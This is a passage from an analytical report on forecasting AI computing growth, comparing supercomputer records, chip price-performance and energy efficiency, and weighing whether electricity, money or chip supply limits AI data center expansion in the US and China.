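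Agencies had good reason to limit power use. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) reports that the 2008 exascale study found that an exaflop/s machine built from existing technology would use more than 600 MW. Its electricity would have cost over $600 million a year. HPCwire put the cost at over $2.5 billion a year. By comparison, The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too* reports that the Department of Energy budgeted $400–600 million to buy each of its first exascale machines.

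Better hardware later made an exaflop/s affordable, but it did not make the old growth rate affordable. If the record had kept growing 1.9× a year after Tianhe-2, it would have reached about 11 exaflop/s in June 2022, ten times Frontier's speed. At Frontier's efficiency, such a machine would have drawn 210 MW, costing $210 million a year in electricity, and needed about ten times as much hardware. A later Department of Energy request, as The Next Platform describes it, was still for machines that use 20–60 MW and suggested a budget close to Frontier's $500 million.

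Large centers had also been saving longer between purchases, which helped them buy bigger machines. The Next Platform reports that the average age of the machines on the list rose from 7.6 months in 2008 to more than 15 in 2013, then leveled off. It also suggests that accelerators such as GPUs made up for some of the lost growth in clock speed. Switching to accelerators gave a large gain only once, because their clock speeds had stopped rising too.

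### Koomey's supercomputer analysis

If power use stops growing, speed can grow only as fast as efficiency. The results in Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* fit this closely. He and two colleagues used TOP500 data and counted each machine once, in the year it began operating.

| Fastest machines | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 2002–2009 | 0.97 years | 2.04× |
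| Speed, 2009–2019 | 2.34 years | 1.34× |
| Energy efficiency, 2009–2019 | 2.1 years | 1.39× |

In the second period, speed grew slightly more slowly than efficiency, which implies that power use fell by about 3% a year on average. Within that period, it rose to 17.8 MW with Tianhe-2 in 2013, then fell to about 8.8 MW during Summit's HPL run five years later. Koomey found that efficiency doubled every 2.1 years for the fastest machine, the fastest tenth and the whole list, although the larger groups fit their trend lines less well. He did not calculate a trend before 2009 because the power data were unreliable, so the analysis can't show directly that power use grew faster in the earlier period.

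The speed record probably slowed later than Koomey's 2009 split, since it still grew 2.01× a year from Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 in 2013. Over the next five years it grew only 1.29× a year, reaching 122 petaflop/s in June 2018 (TOP500, 2018). Splitting at Titan instead of Tianhe-2 gives the same pattern, with growth of 1.90× a year before and 1.41× after.

Separating the two periods greatly improved the forecast, even with an early split. The Next Platform's *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* notes that a single line through all the data, including the planned Frontier, gives a doubling time of 1.35 years, which describes neither period. Extending the 2002–2009 rate from the June 2018 record gives 37 exaflop/s for June 2026, while the 2009–2019 rate gives 1.3 exaflop/s, much closer to the 2.2 exaflop/s that LineShine reached.

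### Two chip studies that disagree

Studies of individual chips disagree about whether computing per dollar or computing per watt has improved faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips used in notable machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. In 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years and computing per watt every 3.0 years.

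Del Sozzo and colleagues found the reverse. For each year from 2007 to 2025, they looked for the fastest Nvidia data center GPU with a published price, which gave them 18 chips. FP16 speed grew 68.7% a year, launch price 22.7% and rated power 8.6%:

per dollar: 1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.37× a year

per watt: 1.687 ÷ 1.086 = 1.55× a year

Dividing one ratio by the other cancels speed, so the studies must disagree about how chip prices changed, how power changed, or both. Speed in Epoch AI's data doubled every 2.3 years, which together with its other doubling times gives the growth in price and power.

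| Chips | Price per chip, yearly change | Power per chip, yearly change | Dollars per watt, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, machine learning chips | −3% | +7% | −9% |
| Epoch AI, general GPUs | +2% | +5% | −2% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all data center GPUs | +15% | +5% | +10% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU each year | +23% | +9% | +13% |

The studies nearly agree about power and disagree widely about price. (The Epoch AI figures could be off by a few percentage points, because they come from rounded doubling times and because the researchers had prices for only 33 of the 47 chips.)

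Del Sozzo and colleagues include the extra speed of tensor cores, while Epoch AI's 32-bit trends don't. This helps explain why the newer study finds faster growth in both speed per dollar and speed per watt. It can't explain why the studies disagree about which of the two grew faster, because both measures use the same speed figure. Among the fastest Nvidia GPUs, memory bandwidth, which tensor cores don't affect, grew 5.6% a year per dollar and 19.4% a year per watt. FP16 speed also grew faster per watt than per dollar.

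**Inflation.** Epoch AI adjusted prices for inflation, while Del Sozzo and colleagues did not. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025. Adjusting for that would raise their growth in computing per dollar from 37% to about 41% a year, still well below the 55% per watt. Epoch AI's later estimates also rule out inflation as the main cause of this gap. For leading data center chips, Epoch AI found growth of 30% a year per dollar, after adjusting for inflation with a producer price index, and 40% per watt.

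The data in Epoch AI's 2023 study end that year, before Nvidia's latest price increases, but they cover a period when prices were already rising. The price of Nvidia's top AI chip rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is an increase of 35% a year.

**The choice of chips** is the most likely explanation. Epoch AI's machine learning chips include consumer graphics cards, and the one with the most 32-bit computing per dollar was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Data center chip prices have risen much faster than consumer card prices. Epoch AI also included Google's TPUs, which had no sale price, so it estimated one from Google Cloud's rental prices by assuming a 40% profit margin. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a study by Martin Baily and colleagues that covers consumer, workstation and data center GPUs together and found that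 prices fell about 1% a year.

The evidence for Epoch AI's ranking was also fairly weak. Converted to annual growth, its 90% intervals of 27–54% per dollar and 23–29% per watt overlap slightly. The newer study's price data is weak too, covering only 68 of 102 GPUs. But to restore Epoch AI's order, the error in those prices would have to grow by more than 10% a year for 18 years. For data center chips, computing per watt has almost certainly improved faster than computing per dollar.

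### Why computing per dollar moves in steps

Chip prices move differently from the technology because the seller chooses them:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Suppose a chipmaker raises its gross margin from 60% to 75% on a chip that costs $5,000 to make. The price rises from $12,500 to $20,000, and computing per dollar falls by 37.5%. Computing per watt doesn't change. If competition later pushed the margin back to 60%, computing per dollar would rise by 60% with no technical progress.

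The average improves mostly when buyers switch to a new generation, so a flat stretch tends to come before a rapid rise. Efficiency also improves in steps, because a chip's rated efficiency is fixed at launch, but profit margins don't add to those steps.

### How long it takes to confirm a slowdown

TOP500 quickly noticed the slowdown in the list's total speed. Growth slowed in June 2013, and a year later TOP500 reported a "noticeable slowdown" and the lowest turnover in two decades. The total changes smoothly because it adds up 500 machines. The slowdown at the bottom of the list took longer to interpret, because for some years the recession that began in 2007 seemed a possible cause. Koomey's first paper on the efficiency of ordinary computers still fitted a single line to data through 2009, nine years after the slowdown began.

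A trend line through data for a few chips needs much more time. For n yearly data points, the standard error of the growth rate, measured in logarithms, is:

standard error = σ ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

Here σ is the typical distance of a data point from the line. For FP16 computing per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues report an R² of 0.93 for the fastest GPUs. Even an R² this high implies a σ of about 0.45, so a typical chip is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.6.

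Comparing growth before and after a suspected break requires fitting two lines, which makes the standard error of the difference √2 times as large as for a single line. The table shows how far growth would have to fall from 37% a year for the difference to exceed the usual 90% threshold.

| Years of data on each side | Growth after the break must be below |
|---|---|
| 3 | −35% |
| 5 | −2% |
| 9 | 20% |
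| 15 | 29% |

With five years on each side, even a complete halt would barely be distinguishable from chance. Nine years on each side would use all 18 chips in the data, and a slowdown from 37% to 25% would still go undetected. These figures also overstate how well the data can reveal a slowdown, because the formula assumes that each chip's distance from the line is independent, but chips of the same generation tend to be above or below it together.

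Choosing endpoints instead of fitting a line doesn't solve the problem. The first chip in that series was rated at 171 watts and the last at 1,100, which gives power growth of 10.9% a year, while the fitted rate is 8.6%. The Earth Simulator and Roadrunner, which took the supercomputer record in 2002 and 2008, give growth of 1.75× a year, compared with 2.04× in Koomey's fit for nearly the same years. The Earth Simulator was exceptionally fast for 2002, so starting with it makes later growth look slow.

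### The AI chip series of 2023 to 2025

The trend in average computing per dollar of AI chips sold is very uncertain, even though the quarterly data have little scatter. Epoch AI's spending figures give an average for each of the 12 quarters, and fitting lines to different parts of the series produces the following growth rates.

| Quarters used | Growth per year | Growth if extended for five years |
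|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2024 Q2 | 7% | 1.4× |
| 2023 Q4 to 2025 Q1 | 56% | 9× |
| 2024 Q3 to 2025 Q4 | 97% | 30× |
| All 12 | 49% | 7× |

A forecaster in mid-2024 could have concluded that growth in computing per dollar had nearly stopped. Eighteen months later, a forecaster looking at the quarters since then could have concluded that it was doubling every year. On yearly averages, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

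A standard way to find a break is to fit two connected lines and move the join until they fit best. For this series, the best join is the second quarter of 2024, with growth of 6% a year before it and 94% after. The typical error falls from about 14% with one line to 5% with two. Moving the join a quarter in either direction raises the error only to 6%, so the date is uncertain by at least three months. A statistical test would still find a clear break.

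That break came when Blackwell chips began to reach buyers and doesn't mark a lasting change in the rate of progress. Growth nearly stopped again at the end of 2025, when most buyers had already switched. The 12 quarters contain only one complete change of chip generation. Epoch AI calculated its 90% interval of 36–66% by resampling those quarters, so the interval can't show how much the next generation will differ from Blackwell.

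Measuring across several generations reduces the problem. The GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, or 1.49× a year over nine years, which happens to match the growth rate fitted to the 12 quarters. This agreement makes 49% a more plausible long-run average than 7% or 97%, but tensor cores were introduced during those nine years, and future chips may not bring a similar gain.

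## Whether money or electricity limits AI computing

An AI data center needs money, electricity and chips, and a company that runs out of one can't make up for it with the other two. Economists call the input that runs out first the binding constraint. It determines whether performance per dollar or performance per watt gives the better forecast.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

The computing power a company can install is the smallest of three amounts:

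budget × performance per dollar

power × performance per watt

number of chips × performance per chip

Suppose a company has $22 billion and a grid connection that supports 300 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, the money would pay for 500 MW, so power is the limit. An extra billion dollars would add no computing, while an extra megawatt would increase the total by 1/300. An input's shadow price is the value of one more unit of it, so for this company the shadow price of money is zero and that of power is high.

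Performance per watt is the right basis for this company's forecast. If it had a 600 MW connection, money would limit its computing instead of electricity, and performance per dollar would be the right basis. The choice matters when a new chip is faster at the same power but costs more, because a company short of money gains less from it than a company short of power.

In practice, money can often buy power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for an off-grid data center at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. The company in the example could spend $13.2 billion to fill its 300 MW grid connection and the remaining $8.8 billion on another 180 MW, at $49 billion per gigawatt including the power plant. It would then have 480 MW, only 4% less than with unlimited grid power, and money would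 again be the limit. Much of the dispute about power is therefore about how quickly and reliably companies can buy it.

### The electricity bill for one chip

An AI chip that costs $30,000 might draw 1.4 kW, including its share of the facility. Over four years of continuous use at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost:

1.4 kW × 35,040 hours × $0.07 = $3,434

The electricity costs 11% as much as the chip. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost of the chip and its power would rise by 10%. A total that included servers and networking would rise by a smaller percentage.

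A lack of power costs far more. A chip that sits idle for a year loses a quarter of its four-year life, worth $7,500, or more than twice its entire electricity bill. The lost income is larger, about $20,600 at the contract rent of $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An owner with idle chips would gain by paying any electricity price up to:

$2.35 ÷ 1.4 kWh = $1.68 per kilowatt-hour

This is the shadow price of electricity for a chip the owner has already bought, and it is 24 times the electricity price in the example. A company that hasn't bought its chips yet would pay less for electricity, because the rent also has to cover the hardware. If servers and networking bring the hardware cost to $60,000 per chip, that comes to $1.71 an hour over four years. The remaining $0.64 of hourly rent would cover electricity at up to $0.46 per kilowatt-hour, before interest, staff and the building. High electricity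 prices therefore rarely make a project unprofitable, but a lack of electricity would stop it from running.

### Evidence that power is the limit

Pilz and colleagues thought power would be the hardest requirement to meet if AI supercomputers kept growing at their recent rate. That growth would lead to a system in 2030 with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware that needs 9 GW of power. They expected chip production and investment to keep up, but no existing industrial site uses close to 9 GW.

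Others make the same claim about the US as a whole. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing, but assumes this rather than testing it. The AI company Anthropic has estimated that the US AI sector needs at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Running continuously, 50 GW would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, more than the International Energy Agency's estimate of 426 terawatt-hours for all US data centers in 2030, reported in Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*. Anthropic would benefit from policies that expand the power supply, and data centers don't always run at full capacity, so 50 GW may be too high.

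Delays in connecting to the grid are better documented. Grid operators have to study how each new power plant or large customer would affect the network. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005, and that the wait later rose to 55. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) found that Texas data centers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while approvals over the previous year totaled little more than one gigawatt.

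Queues exaggerate demand, because developers often apply to several utilities at once. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, and 68% of them lacked control of any land. But even the real projects need more power than the grid can add. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that data centers will add 21 GW of US demand in 2026, while the grid will add about 15 GW a year of firm capacity, the amount operators can count on when supply is tightest. A solar farm adds much less firm capacity than its maximum output, because it produces nothing after sunset.

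Gas plants provide firm capacity, but a new one takes at least four years from planning to operation. Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait for a gas turbine or its transformer at three to four years, up from about 18 months. They calculate that the US will have no spare firm capacity by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, has secured reserves of 14.4% for 2027–2028, about 6.5 GW short of its 20% target.

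Both studies come from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market and may benefit from a sense of scarcity. Still, it describes in detail how individual delays happen. A utility might agree to supply 500 MW in 2027, then postpone it to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available. The utility often pays no penalty.

Local opposition can stop a site that has both money and equipment. The firm Data Center Watch counted at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that local opposition had delayed or blocked, according to Latitude Media. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Developers can move to other towns, so these votes probably delay national growth more than they limit it. The votes also make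 on-site power harder to build, since air pollution is one of the opponents' main complaints.

### How companies get around the grid

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that electricity limits AI computing less than most people think. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so companies can pay much more for it and generate their own when the grid can't supply it soon enough.

Later events support much of this argument. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Colossus 2 has its own gas plant across the state line in Mississippi. The state let the first turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

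Small generators can arrive sooner than a large power plant, as these figures from Pandey and colleagues show.

| On-site generator | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engines running on gas | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

A site needs more generating capacity than its computers use, because it also has to power the cooling and keep spare generators. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has over five hundred 4.25 MW engines, or more than 2.1 GW, for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. At that ratio and the prices in the table, engines would cost $2.6–3 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. The rest of the $5 billion estimate presumably covers fuel supply, electrical equipment and construction, and prices have also been rising.

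The extra cost is small compared with the value of an early start. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year, so opening a 400 MW site six months early would bring in $2.0–2.4 billion. A power plant for that site would cost about $2 billion. Holbrook and colleagues claim that selling access to AI models can yield far more, $100 billion per gigawatt per year, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days.

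That figure is too high to use as the shadow price of power because it describes capacity that serves paying customers, while AI companies also use their chips for training and free users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 2.4 GW at 1.4 kW each. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, or about $10 billion a year per gigawatt. That revenue also covers chips, buildings and staff, so only part of it measures what power is worth. Even at $10 billion, a delay of several months costs as much as the power plant.

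AI companies have also lowered their standards for reliability, which makes on-site power cheaper. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, and traditional data centers add enough backup to reach 99.999%. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and installs no backup generators there. Leaving out the generators saves about $1 million per megawatt.

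Grids could also serve more data centers if the centers used less power at the busiest times. A Duke University study, described by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), found that US grids could take about 100 GW of new data centers without new power plants or lines if the sites could cut their yearly use by 0.5%, equivalent to shutting down for 44 hours. This is compatible with PJM's shortfall because reserve margins describe the hours of highest demand, and grids have capacity to spare most of the time. Using that spare capacity requires contracts and rules that let grid operators reduce a site's supply.

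Construction times are weaker evidence than they seem because they show how fast a company can build once it has power and leave out the wait to get it. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that companies can reach a gigawatt in about two. But it counts from when workers begin clearing land. Pandey and colleagues note that the large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush.

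Training a model across several sites would avoid the need for one enormous grid connection. Epoch AI described in October 2025 how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each would need about 830 MW, less than the largest site had in November 2026. This would ease a local shortage, but the total electricity needed would stay about the same. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split training this way.

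Companies that can afford on-site power are less limited by electricity, but they still face delays. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of operating US IT capacity by the end of 2026, 4% of the capacity on order. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site in New Mexico, had delays with its permits and gas pipeline and switched to less polluting fuel cells. Some developers whose projects failed are now reselling their turbines. A lack of power can therefore still hold back a particular site for a year or two, but over five years the best-funded US companies can probably pay to get around most of the shortage.

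### Evidence that money is the limit

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will have capital spending of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once it does, the companies as a group have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

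The growth rates show why money could bind later even if it doesn't today. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown 2.5× a year and performance per dollar 1.49×, so spending has to grow by:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68× a year

At that rate, capital spending would rise from $770 billion in 2026 to about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.2 trillion in 2028, or around 6% of US GDP. Not all of this spending goes to AI, so these figures are only a rough guide. But companies can't keep raising spending that much faster than the economy grows unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

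The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that computing capacity costs up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, which together imply investment of around $7 trillion. It made this argument to introduce a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that rely much more on outside finance than Google or Microsoft do. The main limit may well be money for these companies and electricity for their larger competitors.

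Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic and reaches the opposite conclusion. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment, although its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans. About $15.2 billion is for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity, and $34.5 billion is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money for the TPUs, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

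The TPU loans show what lenders charge for the risk.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Yes, up to a limit |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes, up to a limit |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom supplies much of the hardware, so it gains from the sale. Its support is worth at most the difference in interest rate between A2 and B, which is 2.75 percentage points, and some of that difference exists because the company repays A2 first. Raising the interest rate from 5.75% to 8.5% on a five-year loan repaid in equal installments increases the payments by about 8%. A higher interest rate, like a higher electricity price, therefore makes computing somewhat more expensive, but only a refusal to lend stops the project.

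Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit AI computing in the near term. The evidence supports this for loans of this size, but most of the money depended on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. On the same terms as the first deal, those deployments would need up to $690 billion of debt, with guarantees on about $600 billion. Broadcom's exposure would shrink as borrowers repaid, but it is far from clear that one supplier could credibly guarantee so much.

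The study also came out in August 2026, before investors became more cautious. The PHLX index of chip company shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders wary. But the fall doesn't show that money had become the binding constraint, because shares can also fall when investors expect a shortage of sites. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

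### Chips and memory as a third limit

A shortage of chips can limit AI computing even when money and electricity are available. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 while its customers asked for even more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. New chip factories take years to build, so higher prices do little to raise output in the short run.

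When chips are scarce, the world's new computing power equals the number of chips made multiplied by the performance of each, a limit that neither performance per dollar nor performance per watt describes. One company can get more chips by outbidding another, but that leaves the total unchanged. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about 11% of the world's stock, so a leading developer could grow faster than the chip supply for some years by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects total production to start to limit the top developers as that share rises. Speeding up production would be hard, with AI capital spending already near $1 trillion a year.

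Memory can limit computing even when there are plenty of arithmetic units. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Stored in 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack has to read them from memory at each step of writing an answer. At 576 terabytes per second, this takes:

500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second = 0.87 milliseconds

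The rack can share that reading time among hundreds of users, but each user's text also takes up memory and has to be read at every step. A forecast of how many answers AI companies can produce therefore needs memory bandwidth as well as FLOP/s per dollar or per watt.

Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run such models is growing 3.4× a year, while demand for tokens is growing about 10×. At those rates, demand relative to supply would nearly triple each year. If demand were now a tenth of supply, it would catch up in about two years. The estimates of current demand and supply are each uncertain by a factor of 20 or more, so the timing is very rough. A shortage also wouldn't by itself show whether power, chips or money was the cause.

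### China has power but lacks chips

Hazy Research, a Stanford group, argues in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) that the US is short of power while China is short of chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues likewise judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) that China leads in energy and that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China could narrow the gap in AI by building power plants.

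US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei can't make enough chips to replace them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output in 2026. As Chinese memory production grows, the performance of each chip will matter more. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

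Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect at a single site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment and infers from Huawei's sales which chips it probably holds. The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

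| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.5 million |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 |
| Watts per H100-equivalent | 2,100 | 630 |

Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's capacity, while the figures in the table give a ratio of 19. With the lower ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Depending on the ratio, Horinger uses 2.5 to 3.3 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would need about 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, which is still more than Colossus 2.

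Poor efficiency matters much less where power is plentiful. At $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, the extra 1,470 watts per H100-equivalent would cost about $900 a year. The supply of chips is a bigger obstacle. Matching Colossus 2 would take almost two million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

Horinger also appears to have room for more chips. Its four finished buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of computers, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that they will use only 216 MW when the fourth opens in December. The lower figure is based on a report that about 76% of server racks in the surrounding district are occupied. A chip shortage would leave racks empty, but so could weak demand or gradual installation.

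The same page gives a cost of $6.4 billion for the operating part of the site, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. That would be nearly three times the cost per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, if Colossus 2 cost a typical $44 billion per gigawatt. But Epoch AI probably calculated Horinger's cost from its power, because the figure is about $38 billion per gigawatt at every stage of construction. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what Huawei's chips cost.

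Chinese companies continue to plan for more electricity than today's chip supply can use. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Chip deliveries predict such a site's future computing power better than its electrical capacity does.

### How to tell which limit binds

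Prices and idle equipment can show which input is scarce.

| Binding constraint | Chips | Sites with power | Rent for running chips | Premium for sites with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Wait in storage | Fill up at once | High | High |
| Chips | Go into service on arrival | Stand partly empty | High | Low |
| Money | Remain unsold | Wait for tenants | High if owners lack money, low if renters do | Low |

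The rise in H100 rents in early 2026 showed that running chips were scarce, but a shortage of either power or chips would have caused it. The premium for powered sites is more informative. The ideal way to measure it is to compare the prices of two similar sites, one with a grid connection and one without. The loans for Anthropic's five data centers don't isolate this premium, because they range from $7.7 billion to $13.3 billion per gigawatt and combine the value of the connection with that of the building.

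On-site generation gives a better indication of the premium. Developers used to get a grid connection for a small deposit, but many now pay around $5 billion per gigawatt for a power plant instead. They wouldn't pay this if power were easy to get or if they had no chips to run on it. Through the summer of 2026, this was the best evidence that power was the tightest limit on large US sites. Turbine prices are worth watching now that a resale market is emerging, because a lasting fall would suggest that the limit was easing.

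The reports of unsold Nvidia servers in late 2026 could reflect a shortage of either power or money, and chip rents help to distinguish the two. If buyers had lacked the power to run more servers, rents for chips already running would have risen. Instead, some rents for Nvidia's newer chips fell in November, which suggests that customers had less money or less need for computing. But the fall was uneven and partly due to new export controls, so a few weeks of prices can't yet show that money has replaced power as the main limit.

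## Which measure answers which forecasting question

The right measure depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. A company that wants the biggest possible training run can raise its budget and use more power, so its computing power can grow much faster than chips improve. A university with a fixed budget can get more computing power only from better or cheaper chips.

| Question | What to extrapolate | Recent growth per year |
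|---|---|---|
| When will a training run of a given size be possible at one site? | Record performance | 3.3× |
| When will a given workload fit a given budget, and how many organizations could pay for it? | Price-performance | 1.49× (average chip), 1.3× (leading chips) |
| How much electricity will AI need? | Total computing ÷ energy efficiency | 1.8× (power for each quarter's new chips) |
| How much AI can the world run? | Chip sales, added up into an installed stock | 2.5× (sales) |

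**The largest training run.** The size of a run is the machine's peak speed multiplied by its utilization and the length of the run. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilization. If every chip in Colossus 2 worked on one run in 8-bit arithmetic for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it would complete:

1.5 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds = 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 100 times what a recent leading model takes. The record gives the earliest possible date for a run, but actual runs tend to come later. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Those machines grew 3.0× a year, so a factor of ten corresponds to a delay of about two years.

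Training computation has also grown because runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that pace, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, which Pilz and colleagues consider longer than optimal. Once runs stop getting longer, training computation at a single site can grow only as fast as the site's computing capacity.

A forecaster can use computing per dollar to estimate how many organizations could afford a run of a given size, by counting those with budgets above the run's falling price. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour and 40% utilization, an H100 delivers about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. That price would fall to $10 million in 7 years if computing per dollar grew 1.49× a year, and in 10.6 years if it grew 1.3× a year.

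This applies to a fixed amount of computation, not a fixed level of ability. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms make training computation 3.0× as effective each year. Combined with annual growth of 1.49× in computing per dollar, that would cut the cost of matching today's $160 million model to $10 million in under two years.

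**Electricity.** Power demand is much more sensitive to the growth of total computing than to plausible errors in efficiency. If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5× a year and efficiency grows 1.4×, the chips sold in a quarter five years from now will need 18 times as much power as those sold today. If efficiency grows only 1.3× a year, they will need 26 times as much. If capacity sold grows 2.0× a year and efficiency 1.4×, they will need 6 times as much.

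Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of 20.2 million H100s. Forecasting the world's capacity requires an assumption about when old chips retire, but at current growth that assumption has little effect on the result. If sales grow steadily by 2.5× a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and less than 3% is more than four years old.

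### A machine ten times as large

A machine with ten times the capacity of Colossus 2 would have 15 million H100-equivalents. The time in years until one exists is ln 10 ÷ ln g, where g is the annual growth factor. Adding that time to November 2026 gives the dates below.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record trend continues | 3.3× | 1.9 | October 2028 |
| Spending stays constant, average chips | 1.49× | 5.8 | August 2032 |
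| Power stays constant | 1.4× | 6.8 | September 2033 |
| Spending stays constant, leading chips | 1.3× | 8.8 | August 2035 |

The record trend gives a date about four years before the earlier constant-spending date and five years before the constant-power date. Whether constant spending or constant power gives the later date depends on which chips the forecaster uses to measure price-performance. Leading chips are the better choice here because the 1.4× figure for energy efficiency is also for leading chips.

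The record trend is the best starting point for forecasting when such a machine will exist, because companies have kept raising both spending and power. The date is still uncertain. Epoch AI's simulated range for the trend, 2.3× to 5.1× a year, gives a wait of 1.4 to 2.8 years.
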